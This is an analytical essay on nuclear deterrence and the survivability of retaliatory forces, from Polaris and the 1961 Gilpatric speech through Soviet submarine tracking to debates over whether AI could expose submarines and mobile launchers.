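Polaris's limited accuracy may have helped. In 1962, Alsop described the missile as essentially an "anticity" weapon because it wasn't accurate enough to attack military targets. The United States could use it to retaliate for a Soviet attack, but it was of little use for destroying Soviet missiles before launch.

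### The missile gap and the speech at Hot Springs

The Soviet Union was gaining credit for missiles it did not have. After it launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out rockets like sausages. Many Americans believed him. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) warned of a "missile-lag period" that would be most dangerous between 1960 and 1964. He said the United States would still have enough weapons to annihilate the Soviet Union but was unwilling to strike the first blow.

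American intelligence had little evidence to check the boasts against. A declassified history from the U.S. Department of Defense describes a "paucity of hard information" in 1960, when Air Force intelligence believed that the Soviets already had a very large number of intercontinental missiles. By Alsop's account, estimates from around 1959 predicted that the Soviet Union would have 600 to 800 of them by late 1962, but by then the estimate was about 100.

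The bluff may have made Americans more cautious for a few years, but it also gave them a reason to build more missiles. Shapley writes that President Kennedy and McNamara began their strategic buildup based on the inflated estimates. This can't be the whole explanation, because Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told the broadcaster WGBH that they had realised by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour.

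McNamara mentioned this discovery to reporters almost at once, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. In an interview now in the National Security Archive, McNamara recalled that the Republican leader in the Senate called the election a fraud and wanted it rerun. The administration became more careful, but by the autumn it was ready to make the point deliberately. Gilpatric did so on 21 October 1961 in a speech to businessmen at Hot Springs, Virginia.

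Gilpatric later described the speech's preparation in the American Archive's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986). Kennedy read the text in advance, his national security adviser wrote parts of it, and the secretary of state made changes. The speech was meant to persuade the Soviet Union that the United States would resist any threat to West Berlin, the Western-held half of a city deep inside communist East Germany. It was also meant to persuade the European allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces.

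According to an account extracted on the website Weapons and Warfare, Gilpatric said that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet first strike as the Soviets could do by striking first. The administration also briefed its NATO allies, with photographs, expecting Soviet intelligence to hear of it. The photographs mattered because the Soviets could compare them with what they knew about their own missile sites. Time's *Our Real Strength* called Gilpatric's speech the administration's sternest warning yet to Russia.

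Soviet leaders learned from Gilpatric's speech that the United States was confident its forces would survive an attack. This raised their estimate of the harm they would suffer if they struck first, and so gave them less reason to do it. They also learned that the Americans had counted the Soviet missiles and found few. Soviet leaders had always known how weak their force was, but they could have hoped that Washington did not. Now they had to consider that the American president knew a first strike might succeed, which gave them reason to raise their estimate of the chance of an American attack.

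The Soviets quickly responded in public. The Communist Party was holding a congress in Moscow, where Khrushchev had already been arguing openly with the Chinese delegation. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, moved his speech forward to 23 October to answer Gilpatric and declared that the threat did not frighten the Soviet Union. A week later the Soviets exploded the largest bomb ever tested, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke.

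The speech's effect on Berlin is also hard to identify. It did not cause the main Soviet concession, because Khrushchev had already dropped his deadline for settling the city's status on 17 October, four days before Hot Springs. It also did not prevent the next confrontation, on 27 October, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a Berlin crossing point.

Historians also dispute whether it pushed Khrushchev towards putting missiles in Cuba the following year. Those who think it did point out that he had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but plenty with a shorter range. Once he could no longer bluff, they argue, moving some of the shorter-range missiles to Cuba was a fast and fairly cheap way to narrow the real gap. In his memoirs he said that the missiles would have equalised the balance of power, as well as protecting Cuba.

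Khrushchev had other motives for putting missiles in Cuba, however. The United States had sponsored an invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow its government. It was also placing Jupiter missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. Khrushchev did not settle on the Cuban plan until the spring of 1962, about seven months after Gilpatric's speech. The weakness of his missile force would have troubled him even if Gilpatric had stayed silent, although he could have gone on concealing it. The speech probably made the plan more attractive, but the timing does not show that he would have rejected it otherwise.

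Khrushchev also kept his weapons secret until a planned announcement, like the premier in Kubrick's film, though he had better reason. He meant to announce the missiles in November, after the American congressional elections. Revealing them before they were ready would have risked the United States stopping the ships or bombing the sites. American aircraft photographed the sites in October, and for the next two weeks the missiles were a cause of the crisis rather than a deterrent.

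### McNamara and a secure Soviet force

Alsop had heard that the Soviets were starting to protect their missiles in hardened sites. In his interview with McNamara, published six weeks after the aircraft took those photographs, he asked what would happen once the Soviets too had a sure second-strike capability. Alsop summarised McNamara's answer as "the sooner, the better".

These words were Alsop's. McNamara's own argument was narrower, and it was partly about how a war would be fought and only partly about preventing one. He thought that a Soviet leader who attacked in 1962 would fire everything at once, at cities as well as bases, because the American reply would leave him nothing to fire later. If each side knew that some of its missiles would survive, both could hold weapons back, and a war might spare the cities. He added that there might then be "a more stable 'balance of terror'".

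American conservatives were appalled that a defence secretary seemed to want the enemy to be able to hit back. But the government had already concluded that it could not prevent this. According to Shapley, an intelligence review that Kennedy heard in July 1962 predicted that the Soviets would harden some missile sites and might build more missile submarines. It also estimated that an attack on American cities could kill 88 million people, even with civil defence.

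McNamara also assured Alsop that the United States felt no pressure to strike first, because its forces would survive. Alsop reported the Pentagon's rule of thumb that the Soviets would need eight missiles to destroy one hardened American missile. Half of the 1,500 American bombers could take off within 15 minutes.

McNamara's earlier statements made this assurance harder to believe. In a June 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, he had said that if war came, the United States would aim at Soviet forces and try to spare Soviet cities. Soviet officials and other critics asked why a country that planned to destroy Soviet missiles would wait until they had been fired. Weapons that could destroy the missiles left after a Soviet attack would be even more effective if used against the whole force before it attacked. McNamara's staff replied that even if a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the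 Soviet force, the rest could devastate the cities of Europe and America. Then in October, Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any missile fired from Cuba with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union, which seemed inconsistent with sparing cities.

A Soviet analyst who read all these statements within six months would have struggled to tell which one described American plans. The Soviets hardened their missiles and built more submarines during the 1960s, but they had begun before McNamara spoke to Alsop, and nothing suggests that his approval made any difference.

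### The deterrent that Moscow kept secret

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart and took them for an ordinary test. Nine years later the former American missile officer Bruce Blair revealed in the New York Times that the Soviets had been testing a system for retaliating after an attack had killed their leadership (Blair 1993, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*). Others have since identified the system as Perimeter. Blair had learned about it from Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had confirmed important details.

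As Blair described it, the military high command would switch the system on in a crisis by sending part of the missiles' unlocking codes to a radio station near Moscow. The station had equipment to detect nearby nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If both happened, it would send a launch order through a buried antenna to rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would pass over the Soviet missile fields and transmit the order, and the missiles below would launch without any action by their crews. In the 1984 test, the first missile carried the transmitter and the second launched on the order it sent.

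Blair thought the process was almost entirely automatic, apart from a small team that carried out mechanical steps. The Russian weapons specialist Podvig (2006) disagrees in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. He describes Perimeter as a way to send orders when other communications have failed, with no automatic response. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, reports that the system would hand the decision to one man in a hidden bunker. All three accounts include people in the system, but they differ over whether those people could refuse to launch.

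At least one Soviet official wanted to go further and understood the need for publicity. Podvig quotes a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for the military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automatic retaliatory system. Under the proposal, the leadership would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". According to Podvig, the Soviet Union never built the system.

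Perimeter could give the Soviets less reason to launch in haste even if the Americans did not know about it. Thompson (2009) reports the view of Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, that its purpose was to avoid a tragic mistake. If radar showed an ambiguous signal, Soviet leaders could switch on the system and wait, instead of firing at once for fear of being killed before they could give the order. If the signal came from a flock of geese, the system would stand down.

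Perimeter could not discourage an American attack on the Soviet leadership unless the Americans knew about it. On the earlier figures, an attacker that sees a 30 per cent chance of blocking the order to retaliate expects to lose 68. If it knew of a backup that cut the chance to 5 per cent, it would expect to lose about 90. American planners working on ways to disrupt Soviet command, as in the alleged CANOPY WING programme, most needed to know about Perimeter. Moscow could have told them that it existed without saying where the radio stations were.

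Publication did not settle the matter either. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* recounts that Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, who had headed the CIA when Blair's article appeared. Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Russian and American officials were still reluctant to discuss it. The United States had similar secrets. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, it authorized military commanders to retaliate if they lost contact with the government and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

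### China's long silence and its parade

China deterred attack for decades with a small force that it barely described. When it first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, it promised never to use one first, and it has not published the size of its arsenal since. For much of that time it had only about twenty missiles able to reach the mainland United States. An attacker might have destroyed them all but could not be sure it knew where every missile was. Even modest doubt was enough to deter the United States if it considered one or two warheads landing on its cities unacceptable.

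Secrecy also allowed outsiders to imagine a much larger force. After Chinese state media described about 3,000 miles of military tunnels, a team at Georgetown University suggested in 2011 that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads. Most specialists thought it had a few hundred. China had wanted to show that its missiles could survive underground, but some Americans took the tunnels as evidence of a hidden buildup.

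Commercial satellites have since made large projects on land hard to hide. In 2021 American researchers found about 300 new missile silos under construction in three Chinese deserts. China did not explain how many it intended to fill. An empty silo could help the force survive by wasting an attacker's warheads, as the empty M-X shelters would have done, while a full one could hold a missile with several accurate warheads. American planners could not tell from the pictures alone which silos would hold missiles.

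China first displayed land-, submarine- and air-launched nuclear missiles together on 3 September 2025, at a parade in Beijing for the eightieth anniversary of Japan's defeat. They included the JL-3 submarine missile, the JL-1 air-launched missile and a new land-based missile, the DF-61, on a large truck. Foreign governments could see that China wanted them to think of its force as a complete triad.

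Parading a missile on a truck proves less than launching a Polaris from underwater. Spectators can't tell how far the missile flies or whether it works, and they learn nothing about how well a Chinese submarine can hide. American officials already knew about most of these programmes. The Pentagon had estimated that China had more than 600 warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. The parade probably made them surer that the force was growing but no clearer about their main worries, which were how large China meant it to become and what it would be for.

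### Reassurance or a claim of superiority

A rival could most easily see a display of weapons as defensive when the weapons could retaliate but could not disarm it. Polaris was such a weapon in 1960, when its missiles were too inaccurate to threaten hardened targets. A similar display today would be harder to see as defensive, because American submarine warheads have become accurate enough to destroy silos. A rival watching a test launch has to judge whether the missile is meant for retaliation or for a first strike.

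Gilpatric's statement, unlike the Polaris publicity, compared the two sides. A government can say that its forces would survive an attack without saying anything about its rival's. But if it claims that it would have more left after an attack than the rival could fire in one, it also reveals how weak it believes the rival to be. Gilpatric wanted this effect because he hoped to discourage pressure on Berlin and reassure the allies, and a speech claiming only that American forces would survive would have done less for either purpose. He later summarised the message as a "margin of superiority".

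The American statements about hunting Soviet submarines went further, since they concerned the part of the Soviet force best suited to retaliation. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) collected officials' public statements and concluded that a reasonable analyst would infer that Soviet missile submarines were targets and would remain so. By the 1980s, targeting them was an explicit part of American naval strategy. The Navy planned to threaten the submarines in a crisis or early in a war to put pressure on Moscow, as Ford and Rosenberg (2005) describe in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*.

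Long judges that revealing these abilities was fairly effective. A former American policymaker told him and Green that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Doing so may well have discouraged them from trying to match the United States at sea, but it could also have increased their incentive to strike first in a crisis. Suppose that Soviet leaders expect to lose 76 if they strike first, 80 if they wait and the Americans strike, and nothing if neither side strikes. The loss from an American strike is limited to 80 because Soviet submarines would deter attacks on Soviet cities. The leaders would strike first only if they thought an American attack more than 95 per cent likely. If they come to believe that the United States would sink the submarines, their expected loss from an American strike might rise to 100, and the threshold would fall to 76 per cent.

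Mahnken proposes a similar policy towards China and Russia. He suggests that the United States might benefit if its competitors worried about the security of their nuclear deterrents, because they would spend money on protecting those deterrents instead of on conventional forces. This could help the United States over ten or twenty years of rivalry. But if a crisis came before its competitors had finished protecting their forces, the United States would face an opponent that it had taught to fear a first strike.

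## Were the submarines as safe as claimed, and will they stay so?

Western writers on nuclear strategy generally treated missile submarines as safe once they were at sea. This was largely true of American submarines, but Soviet ones were noisier, and for part of the Cold War the US Navy could follow many of them. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green set out the evidence and concluded that retaliatory forces, on land as well as at sea, had been far more vulnerable than most analysts would admit.

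### The hunt for Soviet submarines

Geography helped the Americans, because a submarine from the Soviet Union's northern ports had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Yankee class, the main Soviet missile submarine of the late 1960s, had to make this journey because its missiles could fly only about 1,300 nautical miles. SOSUS, the US Navy's network of seabed microphones, picked up the low-frequency noise of the submarines' machinery and gave a rough position. Patrol aircraft then dropped sonar buoys to narrow the search, and an attack submarine could follow the Soviet boat from there. In 1978 the American submarine *Batfish* lost a Yankee in a storm, found it again a few days later and followed it for 44 days.

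The search for mobile missiles on land used satellites that intercepted radio signals and, after the Cold War, drones. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admired the research behind Long and Green's account but expected critics to notice how often it used "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". The evidence on land missiles calls for such caution. In the Gulf War of 1991, American-led aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for six weeks, and an official American survey afterwards could not confirm that the aircraft had destroyed any.

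Tracking many submarines is also much easier than destroying all of them at once. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge, but never good enough for a splendid first strike.

### What Walker told Moscow

John Walker, the spy who revealed the American tracking to Moscow, was a Navy communications specialist. Short of money, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell the settings for the Navy's cipher machines. He spied for about 17 years and recruited his brother, his son and a friend before the FBI arrested him in 1985. Soviet intelligence used what he sold to read American naval messages, including reports on Soviet submarines. Moscow could then compare its submarines' actual past positions with the American estimates.

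When the Soviet navy moved its missile submarines closer to home, it kept most of them in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, protected areas that Western analysts called bastions. It could do so because the Delta class, which entered service in the early 1970s, carried a missile with a range of more than 4,000 nautical miles. Walker's reports may have persuaded the navy to use the extra range this way and to spend more on quieter submarines, but they can't have prompted the missile itself, which Soviet designers had started work on in the mid-1960s, before he visited the embassy.

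A submarine in a bastion gives up some concealment in return for armed protection. Russia and China still rely on this arrangement (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). The crew of an American attack submarine entering a bastion would know roughly where to look, but they would have to evade other submarines, surface ships, aircraft and mines. The drawback for the owner is that the ships and aircraft guarding a bastion can't fight elsewhere. American missile submarines hide in the open ocean and need no such escort.

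Missile submarines in the bastions were still targets, because American naval strategy in the 1980s called for sending attack submarines in after them. The Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. By 2022 it had 50, and in a long war it would need them for many other tasks. American strategy documents no longer openly call for such attacks, but in 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that China's missile submarines would give it a capability "that must be countered".

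### Accuracy, sensors and the last few missiles

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the problem now extends well beyond noisy submarines. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the article behind their Belfer Center brief, they argue that countries have protected their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening and hiding them, and that computers have undermined both methods. An attacker now has warheads accurate enough to threaten silos and better remote sensing to find hidden weapons.

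The case is stronger for silos than for hidden forces, because the owner of a submarine or truck can respond to better sensors with decoys, jamming or new routes. A letter to the editor published by the American Physical Society objected that Lieber and Press had not compared progress in hiding with progress in seeking, and that without this comparison there was no reason to believe the seekers would gain the advantage.

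Two attacks in 2025 gave some support to the view that an attacker can find and destroy an enemy's weapons before they are used. Ukraine's drones destroyed Russian bombers on their airfields, and less than two weeks later Israel began Operation Rising Lion, which combined intelligence, covert action and air strikes to reduce Iran's ability to fire ballistic missiles. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* takes the two cases as a warning for mobile nuclear forces, above all China's. But Iran still fired several hundred missiles at Israel. An attacker may count that as a success if the missiles carry conventional explosives, but not if they carry nuclear warheads.

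Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a first strike would have to be. If a country had 300 warheads able to reach the attacker, destroying 98 per cent of them would leave six. Most academic writers hold that six nuclear explosions on cities would be such a disaster that destroying the other 294 warheads would hardly matter. American governments have long believed in damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that preparing to prevent the larger loss is worthwhile. A government that thinks this way could find even an imperfect first strike useful, particularly if it already thought nuclear war was likely.

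Even such a government would find it harder to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos together than to destroy any one of them. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the weapons of each kind. If these chances are independent, it has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 73 per cent chance of destroying everything, and more than one chance in four of facing retaliation.

### Ten searches or one breakthrough

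The assumption of independence matters most for a fleet of similar submarines. Suppose a country has ten at sea and a rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If finding one makes it no easier to find the next, the rival has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of finding all ten. But if the rival is relying on a single new detection method that has a 90 per cent chance of working, and that would expose every submarine of that class if it worked, the chance of finding all ten is 90 per cent.

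| Chance that the rival finds every submarine | Ten at sea | Twenty at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Separate searches, each with a 0.9 chance | 35% | 12% |
| One method with a 0.9 chance of exposing the whole class | 90% | 90% |

On average the rival misses one submarine in ten whether the danger is separate searches or a breakthrough, so a report that gave only the average would make the two dangers look equal. The owner can protect itself against separate searches by building more submarines, but ten more of the same kind make no difference against a breakthrough.

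A breakthrough would greatly increase the incentive to strike first. Suppose, as before, that a government expects to lose 100 if its rival attacks first, 95 if it attacks and faces retaliation, and 5 if it attacks and faces none, and that a single surviving submarine is enough to inflict the loss of 95. With separate searches, attacking has an expected loss of about 64, so the government would wait unless it thought an attack on itself was more than 64 per cent likely. With a breakthrough, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 5 = 14, so the government would strike even if it thought an attack on itself was only 15 per cent likely.

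Real searches fall between these extremes. The Yankee submarines had the same noisy machinery and used the same narrow route to the Atlantic, so Americans who could find one could probably find others. But a storm could still hide one submarine while a pursuer closely followed another a thousand miles away.

### Did the superpowers accept their vulnerability?

*Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017), a Princeton doctoral dissertation, examines whether the American and Soviet governments gave up trying to make a disarming attack possible, as one might expect if such an attack has to go almost perfectly. Its main evidence on American thinking comes from the libraries of all nine Cold War presidents, and it also uses interviews that former Soviet officials gave after the Cold War. Milne looked at each government's calculations of how a nuclear war would go, whether its officials thought they could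 limit the damage, and whether they expected the balance to change.

She found that by the early to mid-1960s the technology existed for both superpowers to remain vulnerable to each other indefinitely. Yet neither government ever firmly concluded that this mutual vulnerability would last, and both kept buying weapons and revising their strategies in the hope of escaping it. This contradicts a common account in which the Americans accepted their vulnerability and only the Soviets refused to.

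Milne's evidence is better for Washington than for Moscow. American officials regularly used calculations of nuclear war from about 1950, and many of the early ones are now public. Soviet officials seem to have started using them only in the mid-1960s, with poorer computers, and most of that work remains secret. Milne also treats support for damage limitation as a sign that an official thought his country could escape mutual vulnerability. But an official might want to limit damage to reassure an ally, or to save some lives in a war he still expected to be catastrophic. Her study is therefore stronger evidence that the superpowers kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability than that they expected to succeed.

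A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Policy Roundtable 1-4* similarly writes that the United States never fully accepted mutual vulnerability and spent extraordinary sums trying to escape it. This adds little independent support, because the contributor relies on Long and Green and on Lieber and Press.

Milne feared that the United States and China would repeat the pattern. In 24 interviews in 2015, American and Chinese experts and former officials mostly agreed that each country could devastate the other but were unsure how long this would last. The US government had not officially said whether it accepted this vulnerability, and the Chinese took its reluctance to mean that it was looking for a way to disarm them, or at least keeping the possibility open. China can't remove that suspicion by parading more missiles through Beijing, and doing so may only show American planners what they would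 have to defeat.

### Could AI find submarines and mobile launchers?

Governments already collect more satellite images, sonar recordings and radio intercepts than their analysts can study. Winter-Levy described how AI might help. A submarine makes a faint sound, its steel hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and its movement may leave a slight pattern on the surface that satellite radar can see. Any one of these signals may be too weak to identify, but software that combines them might find a submarine that human analysts would miss. An intelligence agency could also train software to recognize mobile launchers from pictures, and China has driven many of these launchers past cameras in its parades.

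An attacker has to find a mobile launcher and hit it before it moves too far. A truck driving at 30 miles an hour can go 15 miles during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square miles. A missile fired from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away might arrive in ten minutes, which shrinks the circle to about 80 square miles. If the attacker needs another ten minutes to confirm the sighting and give the order, the circle grows to more than 300 square miles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that an attack on mobile launchers would succeed, largely because of this delay. Software can shorten the search, but the attacker must still pass on the trucks' locations and hit them all at about the same time, while their crews try to hide.

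In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the cost of finding nuclear forces has protected them more than physics has. He writes that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford a large fleet of radar satellites to look for wakes and launchers, laser satellites to look for submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and underwater drones to follow any submarines the satellites found. A rival with weaker AI would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

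Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales took about another fifth. If AI did all of this work for free, 31 to 51 per cent of their costs would remain, so their products would become two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut the cost of materials, manufacturing and launches by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks component prices could fall a long way, because a satellite's star tracker can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. That seems more plausible for specialised electronics than for fuel and metal.

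The timing is uncertain in both directions. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the software part of the forecast may come true well before the mid-2030s. Experts have also underestimated AI before. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher thought it would be about 45 years before a machine could do mathematical research. Pimpale notes that by June 2026 OpenAI had used AI to make mathematical discoveries. But satellites and underwater drones would still take years to build and launch.

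Cheaper equipment may not solve the problems of tracking submarines at sea. Radar can detect a wake only in some conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. A submarine moving at five knots and hidden by cloud for 12 hours could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of more than 11,000 square nautical miles. Pimpale accepts that satellites would sight submarines only occasionally and that drones would have to follow them. Horowitz doubts they could, because a small drone carries little power, has to stay quiet, and can't easily send messages through water.

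Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. He argues that a country can install and maintain new sensors much more easily near its own coast than in distant seas that a rival patrols. Russia and China could therefore use new sensors to detect American attack submarines entering their bastions before the United States could use them to find the missile submarines inside. A country can also confuse a search for its submarines by jamming signals or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

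This argument assumes that the two sides' technology improves at a similar rate, while Pimpale's assumes that one side gets far ahead. Stefanick's conclusion is safer to rely on than Pimpale's if China stays within a year or two of the United States in AI and can field equipment based on what it learns. If one country opened a wide lead and quickly turned it into equipment, being close to home would help the other much less. Even a much less advanced army would still get some value from building decoys, putting netting over roads and driving its trucks at night.

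The two sides also have different attacks in mind. Horowitz mostly considers a crisis, when the owner has dispersed its launchers and is trying to hide them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale treats a surprise attack in peacetime as the easiest. Russia and China then keep most of their mobile launchers in garrisons, and the attacker has to find only the few submarines at sea. Both countries could make this attack much harder without new technology by keeping more launchers and submarines on patrol, though this would cost money and lead to more accidents.

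Pimpale also expects missile defences to deal with weapons that the first strike missed. He calls the present American system grossly inadequate. It has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If one surviving Russian submarine fired 16 missiles with four warheads each, those interceptors would stop about 24 of the 64 warheads. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit instead. Russia and China would see the launches and have time to build decoys, or weapons such as Poseidon, a Russian nuclear torpedo that travels under any missile defence.

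AI may also help the side that is hiding. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Software could design decoys to fool other software, or feed false patterns to a rival collecting training data. Even a rival with perfect sensors would then have to work out which of the submarines it detected were real.

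Poor software could be dangerous too, if a government trusted it. Horowitz expects people to put too much faith in a new technology at first, too little after it has failed them, and about the right amount once they have experience. He gives the example of the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, after crews relied on a system that had misidentified the aircraft. A government that put too much faith in new software might believe that it could see every enemy submarine when it could see only half of them. It would then be as tempted to attack as if the software worked, even though the undetected submarines could fire back.

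### What a public claim of survivability is worth

The owner of a submarine fleet has a good chance of noticing thousands of new satellites or a seabed covered in sensors, but is much less likely to notice that a rival has found a better way to analyse recordings it already had. Winter-Levy thinks AI makes this kind of hidden improvement more likely.

AI could also make it cheaper to search for better ways to detect submarines. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), by researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compares the costs of human and AI research on codebreaking. Six experts paid $20,000 a month each would cost about $1.4 million a year and might produce one promising idea for breaking a code. An AI system could produce and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars, so the same money would buy several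 million attempts. The paper includes new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems that suit this approach.

The comparison fits codes better than submarines, because checking an attempt to break a code takes very little computation. To test a way of finding submarines, a navy needs recordings from the sea and eventually a real submarine to look for. But it can use its own submarines, and an American method that worked on quiet American submarines would probably also work on noisier Chinese ones. The rival would see nothing unusual in such tests.

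Suppose the owner of ten submarines announces in good faith that nobody can find them. Its experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival has made a breakthrough, which would have a 90 per cent chance of exposing the whole fleet. They therefore put the risk of losing every submarine this way at 4.5 per cent. If the rival has made the breakthrough, it puts its chance of success at 90 per cent. The announcement won't change the rival's mind, because the rival knows it has made the breakthrough and the owner does not.

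Such an announcement can still deter a rival that has made no breakthrough, or whose leaders don't trust the breakthrough they have. Nikita Lalwani asked listeners to imagine officials telling a president that an AI system knew where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. The president would have to risk his country's cities on a system that nobody could fully test in advance. Even if it had done well against one submarine at a time, he would not know whether it could find all of them at once while the enemy tried to deceive it.

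The owner can make more convincing claims about things it knows better than its rival does, such as how many submarines are at sea and whether it has other forces that would survive if the submarines did not. Suppose it also has mobile launchers on patrol, and the rival has a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all by unrelated means. The rival's chance of avoiding retaliation falls from 90 to 45 per cent, and its expected loss from attacking rises from 14 to about 55. The owner can let the rival see that the launchers have left their garrisons even if it knows nothing about the rival's secret.

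This protection shrinks if one invention exposes both forces. Pimpale's radar satellites would look for both submarines and launchers, so success against one would make success against the other more likely. A worried owner would want some forces that don't depend on hiding, such as silos too numerous for the rival to destroy. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect frightened governments to go much further, for example by giving more people authority to launch or by building weapons that fire automatically. A weak state might threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own territory and bring on a nuclear winter. These measures could convince a rival that retaliation was certain, but they would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

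If a rival found a flaw in the submarines' design, the Navy might need years to correct it even after learning of it. The United States began building the first of its new Columbia class in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031, and expects the class to serve until late in the century. A government without a spy like Walker might not know that its rival had learned to find its submarines, and could go on sincerely telling that rival for years that they were safe.

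## Did secure retaliatory forces prevent attacks, or make their owners bolder?

No state has launched a nuclear first strike against a nuclear-armed state. Wohlstetter would have credited survivable forces for this, but other explanations also fit. An attacker may fear even a few surviving bombs, in which case a force hardly needs to be secure to deter an attack. Leaders may believe that using nuclear weapons is wrong, or the world may have been lucky.

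Luck is difficult to rule out as the reason no nuclear power has struck another first. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so the world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years. If the chance of a first strike had been 2 per cent a year, there would still have been about one chance in five of none occurring in that time. Sanaei (2021), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, describes a few hours on 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Soviet intervention in Hungary, when reports came in of a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British jet shot down there, and unidentified jets over Turkey. The Soviet fighters were actually a small escort bringing Syria's president home from Moscow, the British jet had broken down, and the jets over Turkey were a flock of geese. Nobody acted on the reports before the mistakes were discovered.

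The best evidence for moral restraint comes from wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States accepted failure in Vietnam without using its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did the same in Afghanistan. Sanaei notes that political leaders are inhibited about using nuclear weapons and that the long record of not using them has made this inhibition stronger. But a government that refuses to use nuclear weapons in a distant war may still use them if it believes an attack on its own cities is hours away.

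Secure forces alone do not explain why nuclear states avoided attack, because vulnerable arsenals were not attacked either. The Soviet force of the early 1950s and the Chinese force of the 1960s were both small and exposed. Officials in rival governments considered attacking them, but no government did. *The Shadow of the Conventional Past* argues that the balance of power no longer matters between nuclear rivals, and gives the example of North Korea, whose small arsenal faces a far larger American one. But a small arsenal deters an attacker only if some of its weapons might survive, so this explanation also depends on survivability, though it requires much less of it than Wohlstetter did.

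With no first strikes to compare, researchers have instead studied crises, threats and small wars, which are common enough to count.

### Who wins a nuclear crisis?

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) treats a crisis as a contest in which both sides let the risk of nuclear war grow until one gives way. A country with more warheads expects to suffer less in such a war, so it should be willing to run more risk. Across 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises between 1946 and 2001, the side with the larger arsenal won more often.

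Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis and found the result fragile. Each pair of countries appeared in the data twice, once for each country, although one side's victory rules out the other's. Kroenig had tried to correct for this, but a coding error sorted the observations into 17 groups instead of 26. In his version, if superiority made no difference, so strong a link between superiority and victory would have appeared about 0.3% of the time. With the error fixed and a better correction for small samples, the figure was about 7%, above the usual 5% cutoff.

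Critics also disputed some of the cases. The data included France in the 1961 Berlin crisis, three years before it had an arsenal. The data also included the 1969 border clash between China and the Soviet Union as a Soviet victory, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island afterwards. In all but two crises, the country with more warheads also had the stronger conventional forces, so it is very hard to tell which advantage mattered.

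Countries with an assured second-strike capability won crises more often, and this link held up better. It remained true under nearly every change that Higgins and colleagues tried. They still urged extreme caution, because the data were too sparse to show how large the effect was. Winning crises is also different from avoiding them, since a country that gets its way because its forces are secure may become more willing to start the next one.

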